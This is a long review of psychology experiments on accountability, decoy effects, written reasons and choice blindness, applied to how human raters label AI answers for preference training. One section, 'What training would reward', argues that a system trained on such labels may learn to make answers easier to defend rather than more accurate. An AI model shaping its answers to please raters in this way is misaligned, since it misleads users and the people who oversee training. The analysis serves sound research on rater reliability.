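People in conversation usually mention only what is relevant, which the philosopher Paul Grice described as one of the unspoken rules that make conversation possible. If a researcher asks for a prediction about Robert's grades and mentions his dating history, a reasonable listener may conclude that his dating history matters. On this view, the students were cooperating with the researcher, and those who expected an interview cooperated more.

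Tetlock and Boettger raise this objection themselves. Their instructions warned students that they might not find the information useful, but the researchers had still chosen to include it. They also suggest that the effect should disappear if the extra facts are too remote for anyone to connect with grades, such as methane storms on Jupiter, although a person who offered such facts would also seem odd.

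Tetlock, Jennifer Lerner and Boettger tested the objection in 1996 by varying whether subjects had reason to think that someone had selected the details for their relevance. Accountability enlarged the dilution effect when they did, but when the instructions removed this assumption, accountable subjects no longer diluted their predictions. This supports the conversational explanation for much of the harm that accountability did in the 1989 study. It also means that how well accountable people do can depend on a sentence in the instructions.

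The Robert experiment is also open to doubt because Robert was fictional, so he had no grades to compare the predictions with. The researchers counted dilution as an error because the same useful evidence should lead to the same prediction. That is a good argument for consistency, but if study time predicts grades only weakly in real life, the students' initial predictions may have been too extreme and the diluted ones nearer the truth. Laboratory tasks in which people judge which of several containers someone drew coloured balls from avoid this problem, because they have a definite right answer. Tetlock and Boettger note that dilution also occurs in these tasks, where it is clearly a mistake.

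### A rule for predicting the effect

Lerner and Tetlock offered a rule for sorting these cases. It assumes that people know in advance that they will be held accountable but don't know their audience's views.

Accountability should reduce an error that people make because they don't examine their own thinking enough, provided they can correct it just by looking more closely at the information they have. It should have no effect on an error that people can avoid only by using a formal rule they have never learned. It should enlarge an error of judgment that people make by using information that they should ignore but that seems relevant. For choices, it should do harm when the option that is easiest to justify is wrong, as a compromise between extremes can be.

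The rule fits most of the cases well. Subjects who read the criminal case had all the evidence they needed, and so did the people working with the automated aid. Estimating how much small samples vary requires a statistical principle that most people don't know, and the detail about Robert's tennis seems informative. But Lerner and Tetlock wrote the rule after most of these experiments, partly to explain them, so the fit is not strong evidence that it can predict new results. The 1996 experiment supports the rule most persuasively because it kept the task the same and changed only whether the details seemed relevant. Once subjects no longer had reason to think the details were relevant, careful thought could help them.

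Ruscio's experiment came out a year after the review. Its result fits the rule if combining a patient's information correctly takes statistical training, while noticing one's own doubts takes only attention. But if accuracy had improved, that result could also have been made to fit, by saying that the clinical task needed only attention.

The Linda problem shows the same weakness more plainly. People who choose the feminist bank teller may not know the relevant rule of probability, in which case accountability should have no effect. They may know the rule but fail to think of it, in which case accountability should help. Or they may feel obliged to use the details about Linda's protests, in which case accountability should make the error more likely. Predicting the effect of accountability therefore requires knowing why people go wrong, and different people may go wrong for different reasons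 on the same question.

The rule's assumption about the audience may also not hold in workplaces. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting about advertising copy, in which the subjects were staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most objectively accurate information, and it could encourage them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to. Tetlock and Mellers list other harms from the wider literature, including that accountability can make people more susceptible to plausible but specious reasoning and, in some circumstances, more influenced by money already spent. The first of these should worry anyone who employs raters, because fluent wrong answers often contain specious reasoning.

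### An illustration: one serious flaw among several merits

The following example uses invented scores. A user who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks which painkiller to buy. The first answer recommends ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding in people on warfarin. It is otherwise pleasant to read, with a sympathetic opening, clear headings and a reminder to take the tablets with food. The second answer says in one curt line that paracetamol is the usual choice and that the user should check with a pharmacist. The second answer is better because the danger in the first outweighs its good qualities.

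Suppose a rater who saw only the ibuprofen recommendation would place the first answer 4 points below the middle of a scale, and that the rater places the second answer 1 point below the middle for its curtness. Suppose also that the first answer's merits dilute the rater's judgment as much as irrelevant details diluted the predictions about Robert. A rater who is not accountable keeps 55% of the 4-point penalty and places the first answer 2.2 points below the middle, so the second answer still ranks higher. An accountable rater keeps 18% and places the first answer 0.7 points below the middle, so it ranks higher even though it is dangerous.

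The example assumes that both raters have noticed the problem with ibuprofen, but accountability ought to help raters notice it. Suppose that half of the raters notice it without accountability, and that all of these choose the right answer, while 80% notice it with accountability. Accountable raters will then do better overall only if more than five in eight of those who notice the problem still base their choice on it. Nobody has measured these proportions for AI answers. A percentage from predictions about students may also not carry over to a dangerous recommendation, which most people would find harder to discount than three hours of study.

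Clear headings in an AI answer also differ from Robert's tennis because they deserve some credit, but it is a mistake to let them make up for a recommendation that could injure the user. Rating instructions can encourage this mistake if they list accuracy, depth and creativity side by side without specifying which of them can decide a comparison alone. A rater who expects to defend a choice under such instructions has a reason to find something to say about each item, as Tetlock and Boettger's students did with Robert's friends and dating history.

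## Why accountable judges prefer the option that is easiest to defend

Under Lerner and Tetlock's rule, accountability does harm when the option that is easiest to justify is the wrong one. Justifiability is how easily a person can defend a choice to others, as distinct from how good the choice is. The two usually go together because good options tend to have good arguments in their favour. The experiments that separate them mostly involve choices of things like beer, jobs and pens.

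### Choosing by reasons

Simonson (1989) observed in *Choice Based on Reasons* that people are often unsure what they want. A shopper comparing a cheap beer with a better one may not know how much the extra quality is worth to her. Simonson proposed that in such cases people choose the option supported by the best reasons, and that when they expect others to evaluate the choice, they look for reasons those people will find convincing.

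*Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) collects experiments that contradict the usual assumption in economics that each option has a value for the chooser, who takes the most valuable one. In one, by Paul Slovic, subjects saw two gift packages, each containing cash and a book of coupons, with one amount missing. They filled in the amount that would make the packages equally attractive, and a week later they chose between them. If only value mattered, the choices should have split about evenly, but 88% of subjects took the package with more of whatever they considered more important, cash or coupons. This rule makes it easy to break a tie and to explain the choice to somebody else.

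Another experiment concerned a one-day sale of CD players. When the shop offered only a popular Sony for $99, 66% of subjects said they would buy it and the rest preferred to wait. When it also offered a top-of-the-line Aiwa for $169, only 27% chose the Sony, and 46% preferred to wait. When the second player was instead an inferior Aiwa for $105, 73% chose the Sony. The Sony was the same bargain in all three cases. Shafir and his co-authors argue that a good alternative makes either purchase harder to justify, while an inferior one gives buyers another reason to choose the Sony.

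Shafir and colleagues admit that this kind of explanation has a weakness. Almost anything can count as a reason, so a researcher can find one for any decision after the fact. Asking people why they chose an option doesn't solve this problem, because they sometimes don't know and make up an explanation. Testing the theory therefore requires cases in which a researcher can say in advance which option has the extra argument.

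### Decoys and compromises

Simonson found such cases in simple tables of numbers. One table described six-packs of beer:

| | Price | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap beer | $1.90 | 65 |
| Better beer | $2.80 | 75 |
| Decoy for the cheap beer | $2.20 | 65 |
| Decoy for the better beer | $3.10 | 75 |

Every subject could choose the cheap beer or the better beer, and some also saw one of the decoys. The $3.10 beer has the same quality rating as the $2.80 beer and costs more, so nobody who trusts the table has a reason to buy it. Its presence also doesn't change whether ten points of quality are worth an extra 90 cents. Yet 77% of subjects chose the better beer when its decoy was on the list, compared with 69% when there was no decoy and 55% when the decoy resembled the cheap beer. Psychologists call this the attraction effect or the decoy effect, and they count it as an error because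 adding a worse option to a menu shouldn't make an existing option more popular.

The compromise effect occurs even when no option is clearly worse than another. Simonson described calculators by their number of functions and their chance of needing repair within two years, and those with more functions were always more likely to need repair. When subjects chose between calculators with 8, 16 and 24 functions, 48% picked the one with 16. When the choice was between 16, 24 and 32, only 26% did. The other calculators also changed, which makes this comparison harder to interpret, but Simonson ran a cleaner test with calculator batteries. He listed an extra battery and marked it as unavailable. The share of subjects choosing the battery that was now in the middle rose from 40% to 66%.

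### What changed when students had to defend their choices

Simonson's main experiment had 372 students at three American universities. He promised one group that their choices would stay confidential. The other group put their names on the questionnaire and learned that the class would evaluate their decisions from a booklet and might ask for a justification. The table shows the percentage who chose each product when the decoy resembled that product and when it resembled the rival.

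| | Confidential: own decoy | Confidential: rival's decoy | Accountable: own decoy | Accountable: rival's decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap beer | 42 | 26 | 44 | 11 |
| Better beer | 67 | 57 | 87 | 53 |
| Car with smoother ride | 59 | 29 | 65 | 17 |
| Car with lower fuel use | 69 | 31 | 83 | 34 |

Switching the decoy moved choices by an average of about 24 percentage points in the confidential group and about 41 in the accountable group. In a regression that controlled for how much each student cared about attributes such as price and quality, having a decoy multiplied the odds of choosing a product by about 3.2 in the confidential group and about 5 in the accountable group. A pilot study with 147 students also found a stronger attraction effect among those who expected evaluation.

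Simonson's accountable students didn't know their classmates' tastes in beer or cars. In Tetlock's 1989 experiment, an audience with unknown views led people to criticise their own opinions, but Simonson's students had an argument that would work on anybody. A classmate might disagree about whether quality matters more than price, but can't deny that the $2.80 beer is a better buy than the $3.10 one. That comparison is irrelevant to the choice between the $2.80 beer and the $1.90 beer.

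Students may also have guessed at their audience's tastes. When the decoy favored the cheap beer, 44% of accountable students chose the cheap beer, compared with 42% of students whose choices were confidential. When the decoy favored the better beer, 87% of accountable students chose the better beer, compared with 67% of the others. Simonson suggests that the accountable students expected the class to think more highly of someone who bought good beer.

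His prediction about compromises had less support. He expected accountable students to favour middle options more strongly. They did in the pilot, but in the main experiment the difference was only 2.6 points and not statistically significant. He points out that students at two of the three universities seem to have taken the threat of evaluation less seriously, and that the predicted difference did appear at his own university. He made this comparison after seeing the overall result, so it is weaker evidence than a significant result in the original test would have been.

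Simonson found a better explanation in a follow-up study, which asked 100 other students to predict how a class would react to each choice. They expected that choosing a product with a decoy would attract less criticism and be easier to justify. They thought choosing a middle option would also attract less criticism but be no easier to justify, and some called people who habitually choose the middle "wishy washy". Avoiding blame and having a good argument are therefore separate motives, and a rating programme could encourage either. Hearing from a reviewer only when something goes wrong gives raters a reason to play safe, while having to write a note for every choice gives them a reason to pick an option they can justify.

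Simonson also recorded 21 graduate students thinking aloud as they chose. One had rated distance as far more important than variety (10 against 4) when choosing a supermarket. This student first settled on the closest shop, but switched to a more distant one after noticing that it had more items than a third shop and was half a mile closer than that shop. Students who chose an option with a decoy, without starting from the attribute that mattered most to them, generally talked for longer and weighed more pros and cons. Only 39% of these choices matched the priorities the students had stated earlier, compared with over 80% of the others. As with the dilution effect, more thought gave an irrelevant fact more chances to influence the decision. Simonson concluded that the more complex thinking of accountable people doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

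### Justifying a choice to oneself

Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013), in *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, asked whether an argument that would satisfy an audience would also satisfy the person making it. In their first experiment, 62 business students chose between two jobs, one more interesting and the other with better promotion prospects, plus a decoy that resembled one of them. The researchers varied which job the decoy resembled, so about half of the students should have chosen that job if decoys had no influence. Of the 23 students who chose without a reminder about regret, 20 (87%) chose the job the decoy resembled. The other 39 first read a reminder that the job might not suit them and that they could regret their choice. Of these, 24 (61.5%) chose the job the decoy resembled, which is not significantly different from half.

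The second experiment had 242 students and added an accountable group. Students in that group learned that they would write a short essay explaining their decision, that a graduate student would evaluate it, and that the researchers would interview some of them. Some students chose a job for themselves, and others recommended a candidate for plant manager. The table shows the percentage who chose the option with the decoy.

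| | No instruction | Accountable | Reminded of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a job | 70.7 | 70.0 | 45.0 |
| Recommending a candidate | 65.9 | 82.5 | 37.5 |
| Both tasks | 68.3 | 76.2 | 41.3 |

Accountability did not reduce the decoy effect in either task. Accountability may have strengthened the effect when students recommended a candidate, but that difference could easily be chance (p = .13). The reminder about regret removed the effect in both tasks. The candidate task is more like rating AI answers, because in both the person choosing doesn't have to live with the result.

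Connolly and his co-authors explain the difference by how strong an argument each audience demands. "I picked a clear winner" sounds fine to a stranger, or to oneself when not paying much attention. Someone who imagines regretting the choice examines the argument more closely and sees that beating the decoy doesn't make an option better than the other one. The students' answers to later questions fit this account. Accountable students reported thinking more about how to justify the choice to someone else, and students reminded of regret about how to justify it to themselves. In their explanations, 38% of accountable students pointed out that the decoy was worse than the option it resembled, against 15% of students with no instruction and 14% of those reminded of regret. Of the 53 students who pointed this out, 52 chose the option the decoy resembled.

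The students gave these explanations after choosing, though, so some may have been justifying a decision they had made for other reasons. Accountable students also wrote much longer explanations, which gave them more room to mention everything.

The accountability instruction was also weak. Only 49% of the accountable students said they had expected to explain themselves, compared with 20% of the students with no instruction. Of the 39 accountable students who did expect it, 37 chose the option with the decoy. However, students who took the warning seriously may also have studied the table more closely, and Connolly and colleagues sensibly rely on the results for everyone. They add that their instruction combined being evaluated with giving reasons, which earlier research had found to have opposite effects.

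The reminder about regret could have steered students away from their first preference without improving their reasoning, because it told them that they might wish they had picked one of the other options. Testing an instruction that mentioned regret but not the other options would help to distinguish this effect from better reasoning.

### Do decoys work on real products?

Most of these were hypothetical choices between rows of numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies with more realistic options, such as drinks that people tasted, hotel rooms shown in photographs and bottles of water. None produced a significant attraction effect. In several, the decoy seemed to make people less likely to choose the option it resembled. When people could also choose a grape drink diluted to half strength, the share who chose the normal grape drink fell from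 53% to 39% (p = .06).

In one study, 791 people chose between a 73% chance of winning $12 and a 28% chance of winning $33, and some of them also saw a decoy, a 28% chance of winning $30. When the researchers printed the chances as numbers, the decoy raised the share who chose the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When they showed the chances as the shaded part of a wheel, the share barely changed (34% and 35%). Perhaps people need numbers for both the chance and the prize to work out how much of one they are giving up for the other.

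The researchers also failed to reproduce five published studies that had found the effect with more realistic options. Louise Lee (2014), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Simonson's view that the principle still applies, with some caveats. Later work has studied when decoys repel people instead of attracting them. According to *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice*, this seems more likely when the options are not described in numbers, and it may depend on where the options appear on the screen.

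Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, reviewed 460 tests of 15 ways the set of options can sway a choice. The attraction and compromise effects had the strongest evidence from realistic settings, but realism was low overall, mainly because participants often had nothing to lose by choosing badly. This suggests that decoys can influence real decisions, but that the large shifts in Simonson's tables are a poor guide to how much.

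Some experiments involved real rewards. Simonson and Tversky offered 106 people a choice between $6 and an elegant Cross pen, and 36% took the pen. When another 115 people could also choose a less attractive pen, 46% took the Cross pen. People could plausibly justify wanting the Cross pen by saying it was nicer than the other pen, but that is a poor reason to give up $6. The evidence is modest because the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .10), and two of the five studies that Frederick and colleagues could not reproduce came from the same 1992 paper as the pen experiment.

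Tversky and Shafir got a sturdier result from an experiment in which 80 students earned $1.50 for filling in a questionnaire and could exchange the money for a prize worth a little over $2. When the only prize was a metal pen, 75% exchanged the money. When they could choose either the metal pen or a pair of plastic pens, only 47% took either. Being unable to decide between two prizes is a poor reason to keep something worth less than either. Neither experiment asked people to justify themselves, so they show that weak reasons can guide real choices, but not that accountability makes this worse.

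The doubts about decoys matter less for raters than they might seem to, because a rater usually compares two answers, with no decoy, and reads them instead of looking up their scores in a table. The decoy effect matters here mainly as evidence for the broader claim that people give weight to how well they could defend a choice.

### An illustration: quality plus justifiability

The scores in this example are invented. A user writes that burglaries in her town fell from 20 to 14 in the year after the council installed brighter street lights, and asks why the lights worked so well.

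The cautious answer says the figures don't show that the lights worked. In a town that averages 20 burglaries a year, the number will fall by six or more from one year to the next about one time in five by chance alone. The confident answer lists several ways light deters burglars, points out that burglaries fell by 30%, and recommends lighting more streets.

Suppose a rater scores each answer by its quality plus w times its justifiability, where w is how much the rater cares about being able to defend the choice. The cautious answer has a quality of 7 and a justifiability of 3, because the rater would have to convince a reviewer that a 30% fall might mean nothing. The confident answer has a quality of 5, because some of what it says about lighting is true, and a justifiability of 6, because the rater can write that it answers the question, uses the user's figures and gives practical advice.

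The cautious answer scores 7 + 3w and the confident answer scores 5 + 6w, so the confident answer scores higher when w is more than two thirds. The last column below shows the share of raters who would choose the cautious answer, calculated from the scores with the Bradley-Terry rule.

| Weight on justifiability (w) | Cautious answer | Confident answer | Raters choosing the cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
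| 0 | 7 | 5 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 8 | 62% |
| 2/3 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 27% |

A rater with a w of 1 may know perfectly well that the cautious answer is better and still choose the confident one.

Accountability could still help in this example. If it makes raters think harder about chance, they might see a quality gap of 3 points instead of 2, and the preference would flip only when w passed 1. The overall effect depends on whether accountability does more to improve raters' judgment of quality or to raise w.

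The rater's choice also depends on the reviewer. A reviewer who understands chance variation would object to the confident answer, so its justifiability might be 2 instead of 6. The rater would then choose the cautious answer whatever the value of w. Lerner and Tetlock's condition that the audience should be well informed is important because it determines whether the answer that is easiest to defend is also the right one.

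### What training would reward

When developers train a system on these labels, the system earns reward for justifiability as well as quality, and it will tend to improve whichever is easier to improve. If w is 0.6, raters still prefer the cautious answer about street lights (8.8 against 8.6). But suppose that a change to the system's habits could add either one point of quality or two points of justifiability. The extra quality would earn 1 point of reward and the extra justifiability 1.2, so training would favour the more defensible style. A programme that tested its raters on the two street-light answers would not detect this, because the raters choose correctly between them.

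The system would learn to supply material for the rater's note, such as a direct answer to the question, figures repeated from the user's message, several separate reasons and a firm recommendation. Much of this is harmless, and some of it is good. For example, citing a source that the rater can open makes an answer easier to justify and probably more useful. The problem is changes that make an answer easier to defend but no more accurate.

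Some good features of a true answer are hard to defend in two sentences. An answer may be better because it leaves out a doubtful claim, but a reviewer can't see the omission, and the rival answer will look more thorough. An honest "nobody knows" can look like a failure to answer. Correcting a user's false premise can seem unhelpful, particularly to a reviewer who believes it too. Some correct answers depend on a principle that the reviewer may never have learned, as in the hospital puzzle.

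Some merits, such as factual accuracy, are easy to defend. If one answer gives the wrong date for a battle, the rater can say so in a few words and the reviewer can check it. Accountability should therefore do the least harm when the rater has found a specific error in one answer, and the most when one answer is better because of its restraint.

### How much of this applies to raters

None of the experiments described above involved people rating AI answers. Simonson's two studies support the claim that expecting to justify a choice can increase the appeal of an easily defended option. Connolly and his co-authors found no reliable increase, although their accountable students were at least as influenced by the decoy as the other students. Both sets of experiments used students choosing from options presented in tables, the format in which decoys work best.

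The rest is inference, including the ideas that raters have something like a fixed w, that a short note to a reviewer would raise it, and that the increase would be large enough to reverse labels. A regression like Simonson's could measure the increase. Simonson estimated how much weight students gave to whether an option had a decoy, separately from how well the option matched their priorities, and how much that weight grew when they expected to justify their choices. A similar analysis of AI ratings would need experts to score the quality of each answer and a separate group to judge how easy each answer would be to defend. Comparing raters who expect a review with raters who don't would then show whether w rises, and whether it rises enough to cancel out any improvement in how well raters recognise quality.

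## What writing down reasons does to a judgment

Connolly and his co-authors combined giving reasons with being evaluated, but writing down reasons may affect a judgment by itself, even when nobody will read them.

A rating programme might collect written reasons for three purposes. Writing them might improve raters' choices, the notes might help a supervisor check those choices, and they might give the reward model more to learn from than a vote alone. Each purpose needs its own evidence, because a note written too late to improve a vote could still help a supervisor find a mistake in it.

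### Explaining an estimate

Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, used a task with right answers. Participants looked at pictures of bugs and estimated how toxic each was, from 0 to 50 mg/l. The bugs differed in the length of their legs, antennae and wings and in the number of spots on their backs. Participants made 250 practice estimates, seeing the correct value after each, and then judged 15 new bugs four times each without feedback.

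People can judge how toxic a bug is by working out how much each feature matters and adding up the contributions, or by remembering similar bugs and giving a similar value. The researchers expected people who had to explain themselves to favour adding. In the first experiment, with 144 people, the features multiplied one another's effects, so memory worked better than adding and explaining should have made people less accurate. In the second, with 110 people, toxicity was a weighted sum of the features, so explaining should have made people more accurate.

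In each experiment, one group had to explain 20 of their practice estimates in writing, each right after making it and without knowing beforehand which ones they would have to explain. The explanation had to let another person reach the same estimate, and doing this well improved their chance of winning a voucher. In the first experiment, another group instead split 20 of their estimates into the amount that each feature contributed. The control groups neither explained nor split their estimates.

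The table shows the average error on the new bugs, in mg/l, and the share of people whose estimates best fitted the adding strategy.

| | Explained in writing | Split estimates into parts | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: error | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Experiment 1: adding | 49% | 36% | 44% |
| Experiment 2: error | 6.2 | no such group | 5.8 |
| Experiment 2: adding | 78% | no such group | 87% |

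Explaining made no reliable difference to accuracy or strategy in either experiment. Hoffmann and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are with and without a difference between groups. In the first experiment, the observed errors on new bugs were between five and six times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. In the second, the data were about 11 times as likely if explaining brought no improvement as if it did.

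These ratios depend partly on how large a difference one expects in advance, but a rough calculation from the averages and spreads supports the same conclusion. Explaining could plausibly have added 1 mg/l or more to people's errors, but it is unlikely to have reduced them by more than about 0.3 mg/l, roughly 5% of the typical error.

Explaining an estimate made people slightly less confident in it, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but did not affect their confidence in the estimates before and after it.

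This result may not generalise far. Participants explained only 8% of their practice estimates, which Hoffmann and colleagues suggest may have been too few to change anyone's habits. They also earned money for accuracy and saw the correct answer every time, so they already had a reason to think. Because the explanation came after the estimate, it could help only if people prepared for it or learned something from it for later bugs. The same is true of a rating page that asks for a note after the vote.

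### Reasons for liking a jam

In the first study in Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 college students tasted and rated five strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that ratings by the students who wrote about their subject correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.55. For the students who analysed the jams, the correlation was 0.11, or almost no relationship.

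In the second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's. According to *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* (2009), the control group was also more likely to remember the important information about the courses.

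Wilson and Schooler propose a different explanation for each kind of thinking. People who analyse their reasons may focus on criteria that are not the best and base their choice on them. Someone asked why she likes a jam may mention that it is chunky, because that is easy to say, and then rate the jam as if chunkiness were what mattered. People who evaluate every attribute form more moderate opinions and distinguish less between good and bad options. This second effect resembles the dilution that Tetlock and Boettger found, although here every attribute belonged to the thing being judged.

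The jam study has become famous as proof that too much thinking is bad, but an article in The MIT Press Reader, from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, gives two reasons for caution. Students' ratings agreed closely with their written reasons, which may mean only that they wanted to look consistent. Most of them also tasted all five jams before writing, so they were explaining a memory of the taste. In an early version, students who gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam agreed better with the experts, but there were only five of them.

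A student who likes a jam that experts dislike has not made a mistake in the way that someone who misjudges a bug has. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that the opinions people reach by thinking about reasons could be better informed than their old ones. In arguing that thinking about reasons does harm, they assume that people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences. That may be true of jam, but it is a much less safe assumption for raters whose first impressions are biased towards vivid or confident answers.

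The effect of giving reasons may depend on the task. *When does explicit justification impair decision making?* (Mcmackin and Slovic, 2000) found in a laboratory study that thinking about reasons made people's judgments worse on an "intuitive" task and better on an "analytic" one. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted a similar split but found neither the harm nor the benefit, so the distinction doesn't hold for every pair of tasks. If it does hold for AI answers, asking for reasons before the vote should help raters check arithmetic and could hurt when they choose the better of two poems. Many ratings involve both kinds of judgment, because an answer can contain a wrong sum and still be pleasant to read.

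Asking for a narrower kind of reason might avoid the problem in the jam study. In 2016 McDonnell and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge how relevant web pages were to a search, and to copy out the passage that supported each judgment. They reported that this made the judgments more reliable. To copy a passage, a worker has to go back to the page, whereas a reason like "it's more relevant" can come from a general impression. Raters could do the same by pasting in the sentence that decided their vote.

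### Defending a choice one did not make

A written reason may not accurately record how someone reached a judgment. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found evidence of this in a 2005 experiment described in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

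Participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time. Some of them explained their choice by features that only the swapped face had, so those features could not have been the reason for it. Psychologists call this choice blindness. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* cites replications with consumer products and moral decisions. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports no significant difference between the reasons people gave for swapped and unswapped faces on features such as certainty, specificity and emotion, so a reader could not easily have told them apart.

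Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the experiment to AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After 10 of these choices, they saw one answer labeled as their choice and explained why it was better. Four times, it was the answer they had rejected. Raters pointed this out in 18 of the 200 swapped cases, and 39 of the 50 never did. They wrote about as much for swapped answers as for the others, and took about as long.

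One question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". A rater chose an answer that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The page then showed the rival answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest thing in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The rater praised this rival answer as "specific and accurate".

The 91% of swaps that went unmentioned doesn't measure how often labels are wrong, because an ordinary rating programme records the vote when the rater clicks and doesn't switch the answers afterwards. The page in the experiment also showed only one answer, so raters had nothing to compare it with. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, which suggests that many of the choices were close or that some raters were not paying much attention. Missing a swap is less worrying when the rater had only a weak preference.

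Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that people usually notice when their choices are swapped. In their first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful photograph from each of a series of pairs, and the computer swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps as they happened. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants correctly picked out 84% of the swapped pairs. Some could have worked this out afterwards by remembering which pictures they preferred, but participants' pupils had also widened, a sign of surprise, during swaps they did not mention.

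Ten people never mentioned that the pictures had been swapped. Nine of them thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons for the picture in front of them.

Grassi and colleagues conclude that people know their own choices better than earlier studies suggested. If anything, that makes written reasons harder to trust, because it means some people will knowingly defend a choice they didn't make when they think the task calls for it. Wu similarly found that nine raters who never objected to a swap during the task could describe the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

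Most of the time people are explaining a choice they did make, and they may well explain it correctly. But the swaps show that people can give a fluent, specific explanation for a choice they did not make, so fluency is not evidence that the explanation is true.

Wu's experiment can't show whether writing reasons changes which AI answer a rater picks, because every rater wrote explanations. A test would need to randomly assign raters to at least three groups, in which they only vote, vote and then write their reasons, or write their reasons and then vote. Every group would judge pairs of answers where the right choice is known.

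### Checking raters by their notes

A supervisor can read a rater's note as testimony about why she voted as she did, or as an argument about the two answers. Choice blindness undermines only the first reading. If the note cites a factual error, the supervisor can check it, regardless of whether the rater noticed the error before voting or went looking for a reason afterwards. The supervisor can't check a note that one answer "flows better", and learns little from it even if it is honest.

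Grading raters on how good their notes sound is a bad idea. Hoffmann and colleagues scored the explanations that their participants wrote about the bugs, many of which mentioned only superficial features, and found that neither the number of reasons nor their quality was related to accuracy. The correlation between quality and accuracy was −0.03 in the first experiment and −0.16 in the second. With about 50 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a modest relationship, but they give no assurance that raters who write better explanations are more accurate.

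Some kind of check is still worthwhile, because bad labels may not show up in ordinary statistics. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% at random lowered a model's accuracy on fresh pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, which a quality check would probably miss. But the gap between the scores of better and worse answers, which later training relies on, shrank much faster. In a small model it halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and in a larger one when about 33% were.

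The effect of wrong labels also depended on which pairs were mislabeled. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners did limited damage, while reversing them on the 30% with the closest scores almost destroyed the signal. This is a problem for auditing raters through their notes, because errors do the most damage on close pairs, where raters probably also have the fewest checkable reasons to write down.

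Notes can also preserve information for later. Wu asked fifteen language models to choose between answers, then falsely told each model that it had preferred the other one. DeepSeek-R1 accepted this in 1.5% of cases when the conversation still included its original reasoning, and in 52% when it included only its choice. Six of the models almost never accepted the false claim in either condition, so a written reason was not always necessary. Human raters may behave differently, but a note written when a rater made her choice could similarly help her notice when somebody misreports it.

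### What explanations reveal about ratings and rankings

Explanations can help researchers understand disagreements that they could only detect from numbers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected two kinds of judgment on the same AI answers. In one, annotators scored each answer from 1 to 7. In the other, they saw two answers side by side and picked the better one or called it a tie. When the researchers converted the scores into preferences, the two methods disagreed on about 59% of 500 pairs.

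That figure overstates the problem because it includes the 45% of pairs where one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The two methods produced opposite winners in only 14% of pairs. Among the pairs where both produced a winner, though, the winners differed about a third of the time. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people, since an annotator's side-by-side choice matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time.

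For a few pairs, Bansal and colleagues also asked the annotators to explain their judgments. In one case, people who compared the answers side by side preferred the one with more information and found the other dull. People who scored the answers singly penalised the more informative answer for being dense and for not following the instructions. In another case, mentioned in the paper's abstract, annotators gave the denser answer a higher score but preferred the more accurate one in a direct comparison.

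The explanations suggest that people apply different standards depending on how they are asked, but not that either format consistently favours dense answers. They also come from only a handful of cases, and because they were given after the fact, they have the weaknesses that choice blindness exposes. They are most useful for suggesting an experiment in which researchers write two versions of an answer that differ only in density and see whether the preference between them changes with the format.

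### Reasons as training data

Suppose the winning answer in a pair is longer, better organised and correct about the dose of a medicine, and the losing answer gets the dose wrong. The vote alone could equally reflect a preference for length, organisation or correct doses. Training on many votes over varied pairs can sometimes separate these preferences, but not if longer answers also tend to be correct. A note that mentions the dose would show the reason for this vote.

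Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added such explanations to preference data. Their method extends direct preference optimization, which adjusts a language model on the preferences themselves without training a separate reward model. For each pair, the model tries to increase

log P(winner beats loser) + γ × log P(explanation, given the question and the result)

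The first term rewards the model for ranking the two answers in the order given by the label. The second rewards it for being able to produce the explanation of that result, and γ sets the weight of this second term. If γ is 0, the method reduces to ordinary preference training.

Just and colleagues report that training with explanations reached the same performance with as little as a third of the data. With the same amount of data, the model won 8 to 9% more often against the model it started from. It was also less prone to long-windedness and lost less of its truthfulness than a model trained without explanations. Their mathematical analysis suggests that explanations help most when they predict the preference well and when guessing the preference from the answers alone tends to be biased. The dose example fits this if the bias is towards length.

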